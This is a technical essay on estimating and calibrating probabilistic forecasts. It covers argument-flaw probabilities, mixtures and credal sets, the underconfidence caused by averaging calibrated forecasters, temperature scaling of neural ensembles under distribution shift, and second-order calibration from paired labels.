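Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on P(not A) in the record of scientific mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the articles in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were due to honest error. Ord and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

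People also often make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Across studies of hospital drug charts, the median error rate was about 5%, and 15% to 40% of the errors concerned the dose, so about 1% to 2% of all administrations had a dose error. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. Ord and colleagues take 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in one simple calculation.

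These rates measure different things, and few of them measure errors that overturn a conclusion. Most rounding mistakes, for example, leave a result almost unchanged. Someone who counts every such mistake as a flaw should use a higher P(not A), but also a lower P(X|not A), because an argument with such a flaw is usually still right. Combining the 11% from one definition with the 0.001 from another would exaggerate the risk.

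To make the estimate easier, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts. The underlying theory has to be adequate, the model built on it has to be adequate, and the calculation has to be correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation).

Suppose, with invented values, that the theory, model and calculation have probabilities 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999 of being correct. P(A) is then about 0.988, and the model is the least likely of the three to be correct. The formula assumes that calculation errors are independent of errors in the theory and model. Checking the arithmetic again improves only the calculation's probability, because even a perfect recalculation repeats any flaw in the theory.

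### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander popularised a similar idea in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). The confidence level inside an argument is the probability that the argument or model produces. The level outside also allows for the argument being wrong, and should usually be less extreme. Suppose an election model gives a candidate one chance in a billion of losing. If such models fail 1% of the time, and the candidate has an even chance of losing when they do, the overall probability of losing is 0.5%.

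Some critics worry that this advice lets people dismiss any confident number without looking at the evidence. A person with a calculator could probably judge whether each of 1,000 odd numbers is prime and make at most one mistake, so a probability of 0.999 is not overconfident in itself. The calculation supports this objection when the chance of failure is estimated from cases of the same kind. The failure rate of election models is a poor guide to how often someone will misjudge a prime, and a general feeling that people are overconfident is no guide to the failure rate in either case.

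*What's this probability you're reporting?* makes the more basic objection that people who report a probability "according to my model" often haven't said what they mean. A deterministic model produces no probabilities, and the probabilities from a model with random components describe randomness in the system, not doubt about the model. An average over several models depends on which models a person includes and how they weight them, so it is already close to that person's overall opinion. The essay recommends reporting that overall opinion, or explaining precisely what else the number stands for.

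A commenter on the essay suggests reading the inside number as P(X|A), the probability of the event given that the model is correct. For a trained classifier, this number is the program's output, p_f(y|x), but it is less clear what "correct" means. If the model class is misspecified, no member is correct, so P(A) would be zero and the model's output would have no weight in the formula. Ord and colleagues avoid this by requiring theories and models to be adequate rather than correct. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is adequate for many purposes but not for the orbits of electrons.

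### A mixture for answers

The same formula works for a whole list of answers. Let e be the probability that p_f is inadequate for the question, and let q(y|x) be the distribution to use in that case. Then

p(y|x) = (1 − e) p_f(y|x) + e q(y|x).

The distribution f1 from the first section gives answers A to D probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. If e = 0.2 and q gives each answer 0.25, the mixture is (0.77, 0.098, 0.074, 0.058). The average of f1, f2 and f3 is also a mixture of this kind, with e = 2/3 and q equal to the average of f2 and f3.

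Mixing limits how bad a forecast's score can be, and can worsen the score by only a small, known amount. Since p is never less than (1 − e) p_f, the log score can rise by at most −log(1 − e), which is 0.22 for e = 0.2 and 0.01 for e = 0.01. Since p is never less than e q, the score can't exceed −log(e q(y|x)), which is 3.00 here. If the correct answer is D, the mixture scores 2.85 and f1 scores 4.61. If it is A, the mixture scores 0.26 and f1 scores 0.11.

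A record of past errors is the best basis for estimating e, but e differs from the error rate because even a model that works perfectly will be wrong on 10% of the questions where it gives an answer 0.90, as f1 does for A. Only errors beyond that 10% are evidence of failure. Suppose that on 1,000 similar questions the top answer had a probability of 0.90 and was right 770 times. If q gives the top answer 0.25, then e must be 0.2, because 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. If q gives it 0, e is about 0.14, and if q gives it 0.5, e is about 0.33.

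We can't tell from the record which of these pairs is right, for the same reason that we can't separate θ from δ by measuring the machine. Every pair gives the top answer a probability of 0.77 on more questions of the same kind, so the choice between them matters only for unfamiliar questions. On inputs so strange that the model always fails, e is 1 and the three pairs give the top answer probabilities of 0.25, 0 and 0.5.

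Even if a model has not failed in n independent cases, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, since a model with that rate would have such a record about 5% of the time. After a thousand cases without failure, e could still plausibly be 0.003, and ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion would take about three billion such cases. Where there is no record, e can be estimated from the failure rates of similar models or from expert judgement, and it should be higher for inputs unlike those in the training data.

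The choice of q matters at least as much. A uniform q raises the probability of every unlikely answer but never changes the order of the answers, so it can't show that B deserves more attention than C. It is also useless for sentences, because nearly all of its probability would go to nonsensical strings of words. Better choices include the frequency of each answer in past cases, the forecast of a simpler model that makes different mistakes, or the answers that proved correct when the main model failed.

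### Another model with its own blind spots

The mixture is itself a model, and e and q could both be wrong. One could add a second correction, with its own e and q, and then a third. Ord and colleagues concede in a footnote that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, since that would take another argument at a higher level.

Some of this regress is harmless. In the catastrophe example, suppose that P(not A) is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, while P(X|not A) stays at 0.001. For a single forecast, only the average value of P(not A) matters. That average is 0.00505, so the risk is about five in a million. Anyone who can put numbers on their doubt about a probability can average the possible values into one probability in this way and stop there.

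Whether further corrections matter depends on their size. If there is a 10% chance that the one-in-a-million figure is too optimistic and the risk is really one in 100,000, the total roughly doubles. If the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the total rises about a hundredfold. Later corrections are not necessarily smaller than earlier ones. In practice, people stop when they judge that another correction would not change the decision.

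Some chance of error always remains, but Ord and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the situation hopeless, because the chance can be reduced. If two independent arguments each have a 0.001 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers as before, the risk falls to about two in a billion. But if the arguments share an assumption that has a 0.0005 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least that high, and the risk stays near one in two million. Because of such shared error, a second argument from the same school of thought may add very little.

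No wider distribution is complete. If q covers only answers A to D, it gives no probability to a fifth answer that nobody has thought of, and reserving some for "something else" does not identify that answer. Using the model's own distribution, p_f, alone does not avoid the problem. It is the same mixture with e, the probability that the model is wrong, set to zero, which is usually harder to defend than a positive value. Where cases repeat, we can compare the log scores of the two forecasts, but we can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

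### Reporting a set of distributions

Someone who can't justify a single e and q can report the set of all distributions they consider reasonable, called a credal set. For f1, one might allow any e up to 0.2 and any q. The probability of each answer then ranges from 0.8 p_f to 0.8 p_f + 0.2.

| Answer | f1 | Mixture with e = 0.2 and uniform q | Credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
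| B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.21 |

The ranges show what the person is prepared to claim. A is the most likely answer under every distribution in the set, but the person does not commit to an order for B, C and D. A single mixture hides this difference, because its 0.10 for B looks as well founded as its 0.77 for A.

A credal set can also lead to a different decision than a single distribution. A bet that wins 1 if A is correct and loses 3 otherwise has an expected value of 0.60 under f1 and 0.08 under the mixture, so both favour betting. Across the credal set, the expected value ranges from −0.12 to 0.68. A common rule judges each option by its worst case in the set, so a person following it declines the bet. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) traces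 this rule to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

The worst case depends heavily on where the set ends. If the limit on e were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the bet's lowest value would be 0.06 and the rule would accept it. Nothing guarantees that the set contains p*, so the regress returns when we ask where the set should end. A set certain to contain p* would have to include every distribution, and it would then be no help in choosing anything.

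Another difficulty, which Van Oosten and Wang point out, is that worst-case reasoning does not by itself determine how the set should change when new data arrive. Bayesian averaging has a rule for learning, but it reduces everything to one distribution and does not allow for caution about ambiguity. Van Oosten and Wang combine the two by building the set from a posterior over models, with a separate parameter for how cautious the person is. Under certain conditions, the set shrinks as the posterior concentrates. It can therefore shrink around a wrong model if every model in the class is wrong, so they add a separate allowance for misspecification, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

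## What averaging does to calibration

Averaging several models spreads probability over more answers. This helps if the models are overconfident, but if each of them is already calibrated, their average is underconfident unless they all agree.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose that a yes-or-no event depends on two independent signals, each equally likely to be plus or minus. The event has a probability of 0.9 if both are plus, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Two forecasters each see a different signal. Neither knows the other's signal, so each says (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 after seeing a plus and 0.3 after seeing a minus, and both are calibrated.

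| Signals | Share of cases | Forecasts | Average | Event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plus | 25% | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 90% of the time |
| One of each | 50% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% of the time |
| Both minus | 25% | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% of the time |

The average goes wrong when the forecasters agree. Two independent reasons to expect the event are stronger than one, but the average of 0.7 and 0.7 is still 0.7.

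In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) describes two doctors who each put a patient's chance of being healthy at 0.9, one having seen only a scan and the other only a blood test. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor. But the median and every kind of mean give 0.9, because they can't go outside the range of the forecasts. Satopää shows that a weighted average gives the right weight to information that all the forecasters share and too little to information that only one of them has. Averaging therefore works well when everyone sees much the same thing. In 1906, 787 visitors to a country fair looked at the same ox and guessed its weight, and their average was one pound off. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study of world events, participants probably relied on more varied information, and moving their average forecast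 away from 0.5 made it significantly more accurate.

### Why the average must be underconfident

Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_i be forecaster i's probability. Both vary from case to case. If the forecaster is calibrated, y averages p_i over the cases that receive the forecast p_i. It follows that y and p_i have the same overall mean, μ, and that the mean of p_i·y equals the mean of p_i². Subtracting μ² from both of these gives

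Cov(p_i, y) = Var(p_i).

Every calibrated forecast has to satisfy this equation. Now take an average p̄ = Σ w_i p_i, with fixed positive weights that add up to one. Its covariance with the outcome is the weighted mean of the members' covariances, so

Cov(p̄, y) = Σ w_i Var(p_i) = Var(p̄) + V, where V = Σ w_i E[(p_i − p̄)²].

The second step holds because all the forecasts have the same mean. V measures how much the forecasters disagree. Unless they always agree, V is positive, so the covariance exceeds the variance of p̄ and the average can't be calibrated.

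The same equation gives the direction of the error. A straight line fitted to the outcomes as a function of p̄ has slope Cov(p̄, y)/Var(p̄), or 1 + V/Var(p̄). If the slope is above 1, the observed frequencies lie further from μ than the forecasts do, so the forecasts are underconfident. In the example, each forecaster's variance is 0.04, the variance of the average is 0.02, and V is 0.02, so the slope is 2. In the table, when the average is 0.2 above the overall frequency of 0.5, the true probability is 0.4 above it.

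The slope describes the overall tendency. At particular values the average may be correct, as it is at 0.5 here.

### Averaging still improves the score

The average has a better log score than a typical member even when it is less well calibrated. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so for any answer y

−log Σ w_i p_i(y) ≤ −Σ w_i log p_i(y).

This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds on every question, whichever answer is correct. For the models f1, f2 and f3 from the first section, if B is correct, the members' mean score is 1.91 and the averaged forecast scores 1.39. The inequality compares the averaged forecast only with the members' mean score, so the best member can still score better than the averaged forecast, as f1 does if A is correct.

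In the two-signal example, each forecaster has an expected log score of 0.61 and the average has 0.57.

Krüger's *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2026, first version 2024) shows that disagreement determines both the gain in accuracy and the loss of calibration from averaging. The results cover a family of scores that includes the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The earlier rule for squared errors holds for the whole family, so the average forecast improves on its members' mean score by exactly the amount of disagreement. In the example, each forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and the average forecast has 0.19, so the difference of 0.02 equals the disagreement, V.

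Krüger also compares a forecast's achieved score with its implied score, which is the score expected if its own probabilities were correct. For calibrated forecasters the two are equal. Averaging their forecasts raises the implied score by V, because the probabilities are less extreme, and lowers the achieved score by V, because the forecast is more accurate. The average is therefore underconfident by 2V. Here its implied Brier score is 0.23 and its achieved score is 0.19.

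Averaging also raises the implied log score and lowers the achieved one, but the log score is outside Krüger's family and the exact factor of two doesn't hold for it. In the example, the average's implied log score is 0.65 and its achieved log score is 0.57.

### Overconfident members

Suppose both forecasters are overconfident, and say 0.9 after a plus and 0.1 after a minus. The event still happens in only 70% of the cases where a forecaster says 0.9. Each has an expected log score of 0.76, worse than the 0.69 they would get by always saying 50%. But their average is 0.9 when both signals are plus, 0.5 when the signals differ and 0.1 when both are minus. These are the correct probabilities given both signals, so the average is perfectly calibrated, and its expected log score of 0.51 is the best that anyone could achieve from the two signals.

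Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give an equation for yes-or-no questions that covers both versions of the example. They measure overconfidence as the achieved Brier score minus the implied one, so that positive values mean overconfidence and negative values mean underconfidence. In the notation used here,

overconfidence of the average = members' mean overconfidence − 2V.

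Averaging always shifts calibration in the same direction, so whether it helps depends on the members' own calibration and how much they disagree. The exaggerating forecasters each have an overconfidence of 0.16 and their V is 0.08, so the two terms cancel. If the members are overconfident but nearly identical, V is close to zero and the average is about as overconfident as they are. This problem of shared error is realistic. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, point out that forecasters usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods, so their errors rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth.

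### Experiments with image classifiers

When Rahaman and Thiery did their experiments, many researchers believed that averaging neural networks automatically improved calibration. Most had tested averaging on overconfident networks.

The experiments use the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, the probability given to the top answer. The ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

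They also use temperature scaling, a simple way to recalibrate a trained classifier. It divides all the classifier's scores by a number T before applying softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. The researcher chooses the T that gives the best log score on held-out examples. An averaged forecast has no scores to divide, so the researcher instead raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one, which has the same effect as dividing scores by T.

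The networks in the table trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average, then recalibrate | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 |

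The single networks were overconfident, and averaging them reduced the ECE from 9.8 to 5.9. When each network was temperature-scaled first, averaging raised the ECE from 2.1 to 13.2. Averaging still improved the log score, as the inequality guarantees.

These networks were all given the same kind of images, so unlike the two doctors, each had little information that the others lacked. Their averaged prediction was underconfident for a related reason. A calibrated network that is right 71% of the time has an average confidence of about 71%, and its confidence is that low partly because chance variation in its training causes errors. Averaging the networks' predictions cancels many of those errors, which raises the accuracy but doesn't raise the confidence to match.

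*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) shows that the average's confidence in its top answer can't exceed the members' mean confidence in theirs. For f1, f2 and f3, the mean confidence is 0.70, but the average gives its top answer only 0.60, because f2 has a different top answer. If the members and the average are all calibrated for their top answers, each one's confidence equals its accuracy, so the average's accuracy can't exceed the members' mean accuracy. People build ensembles to exceed that accuracy, so they can't expect both the members and the average to be calibrated. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the recalibrated networks had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 2.1 points, so their mean confidence was at most 72.9%. That limit also applies to their average, which was right 78.4% of the time, so it was underconfident by at least 5.5 points.

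Some training methods make the problem worse. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions, tends to leave networks underconfident. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and validation, single mixup networks had an ECE of about 7 points, and the average of 30 networks had an ECE of 13.9. Recalibration reduced the average's ECE to 3.3.

### Average first, recalibrate afterwards

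Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the networks first and then fitting a single temperature to the average. Averaging lowers confidence, so if the networks are recalibrated beforehand, their average is underconfident and no later step corrects it. They also tried applying one temperature to all the networks, chosen so that the average was calibrated. This worked about equally well and left the individual networks slightly overconfident, like the exaggerating forecasters above.

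Statisticians had reached a similar solution earlier. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a method that averages the forecasts and then transforms the result with the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. When both parameters are 1, the transformation changes nothing. When both are 5, it turns 0.7 into 0.90, leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.3 into 0.10, which is almost exactly the correction needed in the two-signal example.

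In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for an average was always below 1, so recalibration made the wider distribution narrower again. This can change which answers look plausible. The average of f1, f2 and f3 is (0.60, 0.25, 0.13, 0.02), and a temperature of 0.5 turns it into about (0.82, 0.14, 0.04, 0.001). Someone who discards answers below 0.10 would now discard C. We can't judge whether that is an improvement from the three forecasts alone, because it depends on how often the average has been right on other questions.

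### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration often works very well on data similar to the data used for fitting. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling reduced a standard network's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.16 to 1.14 points.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, identify which part of a forecast's error recalibration can remove. Let p be the forecast for an input, and let r be the frequencies with which the answers occur among all the inputs that receive that same forecast. The expected log score is then

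E[KL(r, p)] + E[KL(p*, r)] + E[H(p*)].

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when a forecast treats inputs alike even though their true distributions differ. The third is the noise, as before. In the two-signal example, with both signals as the input, the terms are as follows.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Noise | Log score |
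|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Average, recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Each forecaster alone is calibrated but can't distinguish two plus signals from one plus and one minus. The average of their forecasts differs between these cases, which removes the grouping loss, but the averaged probabilities are wrong. Recalibration then corrects them. Recalibrating either forecaster alone would have changed nothing, because each was already calibrated.

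In general, recalibration can reduce only the first term. It maps each forecast to a new probability, so two inputs with the same forecast still have the same forecast afterwards, even if one is an easy case and the other is hard. Averaging can also create grouping loss. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average as forecasts of 0.7 and 0.7, so if the event is more common in one of these situations, recalibrating the average cannot recover the difference. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest stacking as one remedy, because it trains a second model on the separate forecasts instead of their average.

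The held-out data must also be data the model wasn't trained on, and there must be enough of it for the method. Rahaman and Thiery found that fitting the temperature on the training set did not work. Fitting a single temperature on held-out data takes few examples, and they used validation sets of only 50 images for CIFAR-10. More flexible methods can overfit small samples. On a dataset of German credit applicants, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted a flexible rising curve instead of a temperature. It improved the log score of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55. But for the average of that model and a random forest, it worsened the log score from 0.52 to 0.75, which is worse than giving every applicant a 50% chance. The Brier score hardly changed, so the curve had probably moved a few applicants' predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which the log score penalizes much more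 heavily.

A low ECE is also weak evidence of a useful forecast, since the forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain every morning would have a low ECE. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The log score and the Brier score need no bins and reward a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones.

### When new inputs differ from old ones

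A temperature fitted to one kind of input corrects the average error on that kind of input. If the inputs change, the error may change too.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives two conditions under which old data can still provide the right correction: the relationship between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the old inputs must cover the new ones. One can then weight each held-out example by how common its input is now divided by how common it was before. For example, if foggy photographs made up 1% of the held-out set and make up 20% of the new inputs, each foggy photograph counts 20 times. The estimate is noisy if the held-out set has only a few foggy photographs, and the method can't work if it has none.

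Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured what happens without such a correction. They took 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained neural networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each to label satellite and aerial images from four datasets. They fitted a temperature for each classifier on 400 clear images, then added simulated cloud to the test images at five levels of severity.

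On average, the classifiers were right 84% of the time on clear images and 34% of the time at the third level of cloud. Their confidence fell much less. For encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE rose from 3.4 points on clear images to 40.0 under cloud, and was 40.3 after temperature scaling. For encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, it rose from 3.8 to 24.1, and was 25.1 after temperature scaling. The classifiers were nearly calibrated on clear images, so the temperature had little to correct, and those images gave no information about how confidence would behave under cloud.

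Averaging five classifiers with different random seeds helped only partly. For one encoder, it reduced the ECE by 2.6 points at the third level of cloud but increased it by 2.7 points at the fifth. All five classifiers used the same fixed encoder, so they shared any mistake in how it represented a cloudy image. Separately trained encoders might have disagreed more. The clouds were also artificial, though chest X-rays from different hospitals show a similar problem. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), temperatures fitted on one X-ray collection gave no consistent improvement in ECE on another. The temperatures were below 1, so they sharpened the predictions and made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

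This is a particular concern for a recalibrated ensemble, since its temperature is usually below 1 as well. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared recalibrating before and after averaging, using ensembles of three networks on eight tasks with real changes in the inputs, such as new scanners, locations and patients. On familiar data, recalibrating after averaging gave a lower ECE on five of the eight tasks, in line with Rahaman and Thiery's advice. On changed data, recalibrating each network before averaging was consistently better. A likely explanation is that changed inputs tend to make networks overconfident, and the underconfidence that averaging adds offsets some of this unless recalibrating afterwards removes it.

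This matters only if the change is large enough. Rahaman and Thiery added random noise to CIFAR-10 test images, which lowered their ensemble's accuracy only from about 71% to 65%. Averaging first and then recalibrating still gave an ECE of 1.65 points, compared with 15.13 for the plain average. Someone who expects new inputs to resemble the held-out ones should therefore recalibrate last, while someone who expects a substantial change has reason to recalibrate the members first and accept some underconfidence on familiar cases. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, ensembles were better calibrated than single networks on changed data, whichever order was used.

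For single networks, they also got good results by adding unrelated texture images to the held-out set, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, before fitting the temperature. This improved calibration on changed data but often worsened it on familiar data. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration on both.

Discarding the model's least confident predictions does not always avoid the problem. When Lehmann and colleagues discarded the least confident 10%, the gain in accuracy shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, because many wrong answers had high confidence. They suggest looking instead for signs of change in the encoder's internal representation of an image, but leave open whether this would improve calibration.

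## Telling ignorance from real ambiguity

A calibrated forecast of 50% can mean that two answers are right equally often, or that one of them is always right and the model cannot identify which. Recalibration can't separate these cases, because over many such questions each answer is right half the time either way.

### Two coins

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) use two coins to illustrate the problem. One is fair, and the other is a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. A forecaster who can't inspect the coins should give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. That matches the true distribution p* for the fair coin, but for the trick coin p* gives one side a probability of 1.

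The coins differ in what the forecaster should expect from two tosses of the same coin.

| | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trick coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

If h is a coin's true chance of heads, the probability of two heads is the average of h² over the values that h might have. This equals the square of the average h plus the variance of h, which is 0.25 + 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 + 0.25 for the trick coin. If every h from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability is 1/3. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this last case to show that Bayesian averaging gives 0.5 for a single toss whether someone knows nothing about the coin or is certain that it is fair. Widening p_f into p(y|x) therefore does not separate ignorance from real ambiguity, because the wider distribution is still a forecast for one answer and the averaging has discarded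 the variance of h.

That variance matters to anyone who can learn from one outcome before making the next choice. Suppose a player makes ten tosses, chooses a coin each time and wins a point for every head. Using only the fair coin earns 5 points on average. A player who tosses the trick coin first, keeps it if it lands heads and otherwise switches to the fair coin earns 10 points half of the time and 4.5 the other half, or 7.25 on average. The single-toss forecasts give no reason to start with the trick coin.

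Osband and colleagues tested whether common methods make accurate joint forecasts of this kind. They generated classification problems from random neural networks, so p* was known, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p* and each method's forecast, for one label and for ten labels at once. An ensemble was hardly better than a single network on either measure (0.128 against 0.129 for one label, 1.356 against 1.367 for ten). Adding a fixed random function to each member of the ensemble barely changed the one-label result (0.129) but cut the ten-label result to 1.015. Methods with better joint forecasts also did better in a simulated task of repeated choices, but the quality of their one-label forecasts did not correlate significantly with success.

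### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned the two-toss idea into a training method. Every training example has a question x and two answers, y1 and y2, drawn independently from p*(y|x). They might come from two people who labelled the same photograph separately. The model predicts y1 from x alone, then receives y1 and predicts y2. Its loss is the sum of two log scores:

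−log p_f(y1|x) − log p_f(y2|y1, x).

Johnson and colleagues compare the second step to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. The two answers are independent given x, so peeking doesn't help anyone who knows p*(y|x). A model that knows a coin is fair should still give heads a probability of 0.5 after seeing a head. A model that can't tell two-headed coins from two-tailed ones should raise that probability to 1 after seeing a head, because the coin must be two-headed. If a calibrated model gains from peeking, it lacked some knowledge about x.

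The size of the gain measures how much was missing. A calibrated model in effect sorts questions into groups that it can't tell apart, and its forecast is the average of p* over the group. If it is calibrated for pairs as well, then

p_f(y1, y2|x) = E[p*(y1|X) p*(y2|X)], averaged over the questions X in the same group as x.

Subtracting the product of the two single-answer forecasts gives a covariance:

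p_f(y1, y2|x) − p_f(y1|x) p_f(y2|x) = Cov[p*(y1|X), p*(y2|X)].

If both answers are the same answer y, this is the variance of p*(y|X) within the group. The model can compute it by scoring y twice, without and with peeking:

V(y|x) = p_f(y|x) [p_f(y|y, x) − p_f(y|x)].

For the fair coin, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the trick coin, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so p* and p_f typically differ by 0.5.

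Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if its forecasts match the average of p* in each group and its reported covariances match the actual ones. They prove this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. Their requirement is stricter than Hoarau's, which checks only averages. The ensemble that passed his test despite being off by 0.3 at every input would fail theirs.

V still describes a group of questions rather than each question in it. If a second-order calibrated model forecasts a 50% chance of heads with a V of 0.0005 for a group of coins, at least 95% of those coins have a true chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, but a particular coin may lie outside that range.

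For long answers, such as sentences, a ratio is more useful:

C(y|x) = p_f(y|x) / p_f(y|y, x).

C is 1 when peeking makes no difference. If the model is calibrated, the chance that y is an answer p* would never produce is at most 1 − C. When asked about the 2,506th digit of π, one of Johnson and colleagues' models gave the sentence "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%. Even a true sentence could get a probability this low, because there are many ways to word it. After peeking at the same sentence, the model raised the probability only to 3.2%, because the wording was still hard to predict. C was therefore 0.25, and the bound allows up to a 75% chance that the statement is false.

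### Images, digits and thin ice

Testing these estimates requires knowing p*. Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each image, and treated the share of people choosing each label as p*. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's variance estimate with the squared distance between its forecasts and the human frequencies, both summed over the labels. SNGP is a network whose last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which provides its own uncertainty estimate.

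| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, own estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's variance was the same on both versions, although its error nearly tripled. All the methods trained on two labels per image, but the first two treated them as separate examples, so the improvement comes from keeping the labels together. Accuracy barely fell. The networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage them. "Truth" here means how people label a blurry picture, which can differ from what the picture shows.

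The π model was a small language model trained on pairs of true statements about digits of π. When it made 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false ones was generally a little below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. But some values of C were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were above 10,000. The extreme values tended to occur when the first sentence was malformed.

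In a third test, a model learned routes across a frozen lake from experts who knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. When it couldn't, a model that simply imitated the experts would cross the ice at random. Both experts in a training pair faced the same unsafe patch, so one expert's route helped predict the other's. When the patch was hidden, C was low for routes across the lake, and the model rejected them and walked around the lake instead.

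### Where the second answer comes from

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why one answer per question isn't enough to tell ignorance from real ambiguity. Suppose a model gives many X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not. If each scan comes with one doctor's verdict, the data look the same in both cases. With a second, independent verdict on each scan, the doctors disagree on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

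Second answers are easy to get when several people can label the same image, or when a small model learns from a large one that can answer repeatedly. But a patient's health outcome happens only once. Copying that single answer doesn't help, because the two copies always agree and the model learns to treat all its uncertainty as ignorance.

Whether two people's answers are independent also depends on what they know. Two translators of "Are you coming?" who both saw the speaker address a friend will both write "Tu viens ?". If 60% of speakers address a friend and both translators always see who is being addressed, the covariance for that answer is 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. If the translators see only the text and each independently chooses that answer 60% of the time, the covariance is zero. The missing context therefore counts as ignorance in the first dataset and as ambiguity in the second. Doctors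 who discuss a scan before answering would also give correlated answers, making a model look more ignorant than it is.

Pairs are also useful for checking a model trained on single answers. When one forecast is compared with two independent answers to the same question, the two errors share the same bias but have separate noise, so their product averages to the squared bias. In the earlier taxi example, all five networks predicted 12 minutes for trips that average 10, so comparing the networks did not reveal the bias. Multiplying the errors for two trips under the same conditions, and averaging over many such pairs, would give 4, the square of the 2-minute bias. Johnson and colleagues use this product for yes-or-no questions to build confidence intervals around p* without assuming that the model is calibrated.

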